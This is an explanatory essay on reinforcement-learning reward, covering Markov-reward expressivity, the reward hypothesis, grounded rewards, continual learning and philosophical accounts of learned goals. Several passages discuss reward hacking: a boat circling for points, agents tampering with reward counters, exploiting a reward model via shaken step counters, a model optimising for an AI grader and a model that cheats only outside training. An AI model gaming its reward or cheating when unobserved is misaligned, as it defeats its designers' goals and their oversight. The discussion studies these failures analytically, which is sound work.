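Evidence about large systems and long tasks comes mainly from developers and outside evaluators. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks assigned to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

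METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, also from November 2026, reports that on tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

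These two findings are compatible. If success rose from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 40% on open-ended ones, both would have improved while the gap grew from 20 points to 50. Users' impressions sometimes fit the idea of a gap. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) he suspects that it aims at what an AI grader would rate highly.

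Observations from use can't establish that rewards work well where a program can check the result and badly elsewhere. Developers keep most details of their training private, so outsiders don't know which tasks had rewards, what kind they were, or how much practice each task received. Some tasks, such as writing code that serves models, may be hard even if a program can check the result. A performance gap between the two kinds of task could also come from the measurement, since evaluators can score a proof far more reliably than a strategy.

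An agent's success rate also depends on which tasks people give it. Suppose staff give an agent 50 tasks of a kind it completes 70% of the time and 50 of a kind it completes 10% of the time. Its overall success rate is 40%. If staff learn from experience and give it only 25 of the second kind, the rate rises to 50%, although the agent hasn't changed. The rate could instead fall if the agent's successes lead people to trust it with harder work.

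## Arguments about what reward can express and whose goal is learned

OpenAI's boat went in circles because it earned points for hitting targets. Its designers could have rewarded finishing the race instead, but that would work only if some reward matched what they wanted. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that such a reward always exists, an idea called the reward hypothesis. In his wording, which Taha gives in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Even if the hypothesis is true, people may not be able to find the right reward, and a system trained on it may not end up pursuing the goal.

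### Collecting pebbles

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes a different claim, that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve to maximise reward. One of its examples is an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or build a company. On this view, the agent needs these abilities because the world is complex, so almost any reward would be enough to produce them.

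This could be true even if the reward hypothesis is false, because collecting pebbles could still take intelligence whether or not every goal has a matching reward.

Silver and colleagues argue that abilities nobody rewarded will appear because they help to earn a simple reward. This is a stronger claim than that a designer can produce an ability by rewarding it directly. AlphaZero is good evidence for it in chess, since it received a reward only for the final result and still learned about king safety. But the boat also had a simple reward, and it could earn that reward by circling a lagoon, which took little intelligence. An agent needs an ability only if there is no easier way to score, so a pebble collector that could tamper with its own counter might never need to understand tides.

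Glukhov (2022) argues in *Reward is not enough* that reward can't explain knowledge, language or social intelligence, and that the proposal largely repeats radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already answered that comparison by pointing out that their agents can build and use internal states.

"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful enough learner in a rich environment would acquire these abilities in practice, though it gives no guarantee about how much experience the learner would need. Language models got many of the same abilities from predicting human text before receiving any reward, so reward isn't the only way to acquire them. Experiments could settle whether reward is enough by itself, but the clearest successes in learning from scratch are still in games and simulations.

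### Two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals have no matching Markov reward. This is the usual kind of reward, and it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Their main counterexample has only two states and two actions.

An agent presses a red or a blue button in room 1, then a red or a blue button in room 2. The designer wants it to press two different colours, in either order. In room 1 the reward is a for red and b for blue, and in room 2 it is c for red and d for blue.

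| Buttons pressed | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | a + d | Yes |
| Blue, red | b + c | Yes |
| Red, red | a + c | No |
| Blue, blue | b + d | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies earn 10, the unacceptable ones also average 10, so at least one of them must earn 10 or more. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row.

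*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward in effect determines a list of best actions for each state, and every policy that keeps to these lists is optimal. This rules out the goal "always go in the same direction". On a grid of 25 squares, a reward that makes going in any one direction throughout optimal must make all four directions optimal in every square. All 4²⁵ (about 10¹⁵) policies that assign one direction to each square are then optimal, but only four of them keep to the same direction. A reward also can't make an even mix of rock, paper and scissors the only best policy, because always playing rock would be just as good.

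The designer could work around this by rewarding red in room 1 and blue in room 2, and the agent would behave acceptably. But that reward would leave out the fact that the opposite order is equally good, which would matter if the red button in room 1 sometimes jammed.

Abel and colleagues also drew acceptable policies at random in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the resulting goals had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random goals probably aren't typical of what people want, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary tasks. A more practical result is that a goal can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. This matters to designers who don't know where their agent will work.

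Adding memory to the state solves the button problem. If the state in room 2 includes the colour pressed in room 1, the designer can give a reward of 1 for switching colours. Remembering one colour adds few states, but a goal that depends on all of the last 20 presses could need about a million (2²⁰) remembered histories, and a look-up table needs more experience the more states there are. A language model's state already includes the whole text so far, so a reward at the end can easily depend on whether the spelling was consistent throughout.

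### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals have a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. The preferences match a Markov reward if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
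2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

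The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a number u(h) for every history h, such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher average. The change in u at each step could serve as a reward, but computing it might require a memory of everything that had happened. The fifth axiom removes that requirement by making

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

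This is the familiar return, with a discount that can vary from step to step.

The button goal breaks the fifth axiom. Let D be the worth of pressing blue in room 2 minus the worth of pressing red there. After a red press the designer prefers blue, so γ(red) × D must be positive. After a blue press the designer prefers red, so γ(blue) × D must be negative. Since γ is never negative, no value of D satisfies both conditions.

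The theorem is sound, and a version exists in the proof checker Lean, but people can still dispute whether real goals satisfy its conditions. Bowling and colleagues also assume that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. This excludes another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which the designer cares, as designers often do, what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Suppose one model is honest and another would cheat, but only in a situation that never comes up in training. Their training histories are identical, so no reward computed from those histories can be higher for the honest one.

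### Limits, risks and things nobody can compare

A limit on an average breaks the third axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with an abstract example. For a more concrete one, suppose a taxi company wants the highest average speed score, provided that its average safety score doesn't fall below 0.

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when the company splits its trips between one of these options and C. Splitting them between B and C gives an average speed of 5 and an average safety of 0, while splitting them between A and C gives an average speed of only 2.

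The company could combine the scores into one reward, speed + λ × safety, but no value of λ would make the even split it wants better than every other policy. The best policy is always to take B if λ is below 5, which breaks the limit, and always to take C if λ is above 5, which is slow. At exactly 5, B and C tie, so the even split is no better than always taking B.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* against treating the axioms as harmless, because anyone who writes down a reward forces the goal to obey all five. They say that person should ask whether the goal ought to obey them. They cite a paradox about risk that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people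 would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. The only difference between the two pairs is that both options in the first include an extra 89% chance of $1 million, so the third axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

A cautious person who values a second million less than the first can still satisfy the first four axioms, and a reward can reflect this caution if the state includes the running total. But no amount of memory makes the Allais choices consistent with the third axiom. Bowling and colleagues would answer that people's goals are distinct from their sometimes irrational behaviour. Experiments can measure how many people make the Allais choices, and how many change their minds when someone explains the inconsistency, but they can't establish which choice is right.

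*Three Dogmas* also questions completeness, the assumption that a person can always rank two options or be indifferent between them. Happiness and justice may have no common measure, and perhaps neither do a walk on the beach and breakfast. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If someone is indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a dollar to the walk should make them prefer it. If it doesn't, they weren't indifferent and may have no ranking at all. Evidence can therefore show whether people's preferences have such gaps, but a reward can't represent them. When a reward model scores tact and accuracy together, its scores imply how much of one makes up for a loss of the other, even if nobody chose that tradeoff.

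### Rewards from the world

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on *Reward is enough*, later argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) for taking rewards from measured consequences. They contrast an expert who scores a cake recipe in advance with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. They call the eater's report a grounded reward. They argue that an agent that depends on advance judgements can't discover strategies that its judges undervalue. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

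No single measurement captures what a user wants, so one proposal is to use a network that combines several into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The combination would be adjusted over time using the user's reported satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of automatic learning.

The proposal seems sensible, but grounding a reward doesn't protect it from hacking, since the boat's points were also a measured consequence of its actions. The combining network is a kind of reward model, and the agent can exploit its errors between corrections, for instance by getting the user to shake a step counter. Whether corrections would come often enough has to be tested, and the test would be slow for a goal such as better health.

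### A world too big to finish learning

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left the company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton as saying that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas. The lab wants agents that learn throughout their working lives. Sutton's 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture* describes a design in which every component keeps learning and every weight has its own adjustable learning rate. According to Sequoia Capital's interview with the founders, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the lab is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

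Their main argument is the "big world hypothesis". The world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so everything an agent knows is an approximation it has to keep updating. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version in which even a very large agent faces this limit, because the agent is part of the environment.

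For example, suppose an action gives a reward of 1 for 20 tries in a row, then 0 for the next 20, and so on, for reasons the agent can't observe. If the learning rate shrinks towards zero, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires, the agent's estimate of the reward settles near 0.5 and the average squared error is about 0.25. With a constant learning rate of 0.5, the error halves with each try after a switch, and the average squared error is about 0.07. A larger agent could learn to count to 20 and predict the switches, but in a big enough world it would meet other patterns too complex for it.

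This shows that an agent has to keep adapting, which *Three Dogmas* also recommends over learning that stops once it finds a solution. It doesn't show that the weights have to change. Demircan and colleagues found that a language model with frozen weights could improve at simple reward tasks just by reading the results so far. A fair test would compare a frozen model with a long memory to a model that updates its weights, running both for months on the same stream of experience with the same computing power.

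In June 2026, Rich Sutton argued that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, as reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. By November, systems built on language models had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which is some evidence against this. He could reply that reward training and proof checkers supplied the evaluation, but then his claim would be only about imitation.

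Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a more direct test of whether reward is enough. Huang and Lin, who write on behalf of an investor, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a system with no pre-training that is meant to discover everything through its own experience. A failure would be hard to interpret, since it might only mean that the system had too little experience.

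### What stands out to an expert

Even if a reward matches its designers' goal and a system learns to pursue that goal, people disagree about whether the goal belongs to the system or only to those who chose the reward.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence from the 1960s onwards, describes in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) how a chess player's view of the board changes with experience. He credits the account to his brother Stuart. Beginners apply rules to features they can identify in isolation, such as the balance of pieces. More experienced players notice things that depend on the whole position, such as weakness on the king's side. Competent players set a goal and look for whatever is relevant to it. After much practice, a player sees the position as tending towards a certain outcome, and some parts of it stand out. A grandmaster sees the right move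 almost at once.

Dreyfus argued that a sense of what is relevant depends on being involved in an activity. This sense draws on interests, feelings, motivations and bodily skills, and he thought it hopeless to write all of these down as facts and rules.

He was more open-minded about machines that learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, considered networks that strengthen their connections after successes and weaken them after failures, and judged it too early to assess them. They worried about generalisation, because a network has so many adjustable connections that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine how it will respond to a new one. They retell a legend about an army network that seemed to have learned to detect tanks in a wood, until someone noticed that all the tank photographs had been taken on sunny days. They remark that one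 could call this a failure to generalise, or say that the network had been using a different definition all along. They concluded that a network would match people's judgements of similarity only if it had the brain's structure and a human upbringing.

The brothers saw no theoretical reason for networks to fail at chess, where bodily needs hardly matter. But they expected a network to need conceptual understanding, as a human beginner does, before it could benefit from massive experience. AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, which showed that conceptual understanding doesn't have to come first.

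The Dreyfus brothers' worry about generalisation has held up better. The CoinRun agent, like the network in the tank story, learned to respond to something that merely coincided with the intended target during training. But generalisation isn't arbitrary, since Brown and Young could usually predict their agents' preferences from training history alone. Pre-training on human text may also supply some of the shared upbringing the brothers thought necessary, although nobody has shown that it gives a model a human sense of relevance.

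Dreyfus's account suggests a further objection, which better play wouldn't answer. Winning matters to a chess player, who can be proud or ashamed of a game, but MENACE would learn to lose just as readily if its operator added beads after losses and removed them after wins. On this view, a position is promising for the machine only because a person decided that winning counts.

### Where a goal comes from

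The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a different view in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He starts from Fred Dretske's account, in which agency depends on learning to respond selectively to inputs. Systems trained on labelled examples and systems trained on reward both meet that standard. Butlin argues that reward training adds something because it is sensitive to an output's consequences. A system trained this way learns to use the effects of its outputs on its later inputs to do well over a whole episode, while a system trained on labels only learns to give a better output for each input.

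In the corridor of five squares, for example, an agent learns to leave s1 only because of what comes later. Biologists similarly explain that hearts pump blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive. This gives the heart a function whether or not anybody intended it. If learning works like selection, a trained system's behaviour has a function that comes from its own history of successes.

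Evolution supplied the signals that shape human learning, but nobody concludes that a person's hunger belongs to evolution. A goal therefore can't count as borrowed just because it came from outside. This is a good answer to at least the simplest form of the objection that a machine's learned goal is borrowed.

The argument has awkward consequences, though. MENACE's beads also change according to how whole games turn out, so it seems to qualify as an agent with the goal of winning. Butlin can accept this if he has a minimal kind of agency in mind. A harder case is a network that learned by imitation to behave identically to one trained by reward. If goals depend on a history of reward, only the reward-trained network has them, yet no test of behaviour would distinguish the two. History can also leave the goal undetermined, since the CoinRun agent's successes fit both heading right and reaching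 the coin. Researchers can find out which of these the agent pursues by moving the coin, but they couldn't determine by experiment whether pursuing it is enough to make the goal the agent's own.

### Values in the way situations divide

The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of what people and other animals value lies in how they divide up the possibilities in the first place. She thinks it is a mistake to look for an agent's values only in its rewards and its estimates of future reward.

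Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot's look-up table has one entry for the state "parcel left at the door", whether the parcel is left in the dry or in the rain. If 90% of these deliveries are worth 1 and the other 10% are worth −1, the state's value settles at 0.8. The robot can't learn to prefer dry doorsteps, however long it trains, because they have no separate entry. Whoever defined the states has already decided that rain doesn't matter. Michie made a similar decision when he let mirror-image positions share a matchbox.

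Aronowitz's argument can be tested on neural networks because they partly learn their own divisions. Researchers could use probes to find which distinctions a trained network keeps, then change the reward so that a distinction it dropped becomes important. If the division matters as the argument suggests, this network should learn the new task more slowly than one that kept the distinction.

One objection is that failing to distinguish two things doesn't necessarily express a value. A colour-blind person doesn't think red and green are equally good just because they look alike. The argument is most convincing when an agent could have drawn a distinction but learned not to. A probe alone can't show whether the agent learned to ignore the distinction or was unable to perceive it.

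### Reward as evidence

Paul de Font-Reaulx's talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (May 2026) begins with a conflict between two jobs that reward has in the standard theory. Reward supplies the signal that updates an agent's estimates, and it is also what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in people does both.

Simple inborn signals, such as the response to sugar, suit the first job, and the dopamine recordings fit them well. But if such signals were also the target, love and science would only be ways of producing them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. Acquired goals, such as the well-being of one's children, are more plausible targets, but people have to learn them, and learning needs a target already in place.

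His solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and maximise. He compares this with sight, in which a pattern of light on the retina informs the brain about a distant object but is not what the brain represents. On this account, an artificially produced reward is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its source. Reflection can also change a value directly, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

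Bayes' rule shows how the discounting would work. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a food is good for it. It also thinks that good food tastes sweet 80% of the time and bad food 40% of the time. A sweet taste raises the probability that the food is good to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. If the agent knows that an electrode is producing the taste, sweetness is equally likely whether the food is good or bad, and the probability stays at 50%.

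Temporal-difference learning doesn't need this reasoning to reach the right values if the signals are correct on average. If something with a basic value of 1 produces signals of 0 and 2 equally often, the estimate settles at 1 under the usual conditions. But consistently misleading signals lead to wrong estimates. For example, a sugary food with a basic value of 0.2 that always produces a signal of 1 will end up with an estimate of 1.

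De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind wouldn't tamper with its own reward, since that would mean manufacturing misleading evidence. Turner also denies that reward has to be the target, but his reason is that reward can shape a policy that never represents it. De Font-Reaulx's agent represents basic value as well as the signal, and his conclusion depends on what the agent takes basic value to be. An agent that starts out fairly sure that basic value is the signal would see nothing misleading about tampering with it. If the two have always agreed in its experience, nothing it has observed would correct it. The theory therefore has to explain where the agent's first assumptions about basic value come from, which is a version of the problem it raises for acquired goals.

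He denies that the theory requires real value in the world. A man could organise his life around maximising holiness, and psychologists could explain his behaviour even if nothing is holy. Experiments on learning can't establish whether anything makes the man's estimates of holiness correct.

To test whether people treat reward as evidence of a choice's value or as the target itself, researchers could give volunteers pleasant stimulation after certain choices and truthfully tell half of them that a machine produces it whatever they choose. If reward is evidence, the informed group should learn to value those choices less than the others do. If the signal itself is the target, knowing its source should make little difference. Lower values reported by the informed group would need careful interpretation, because their habits might still follow the signal.
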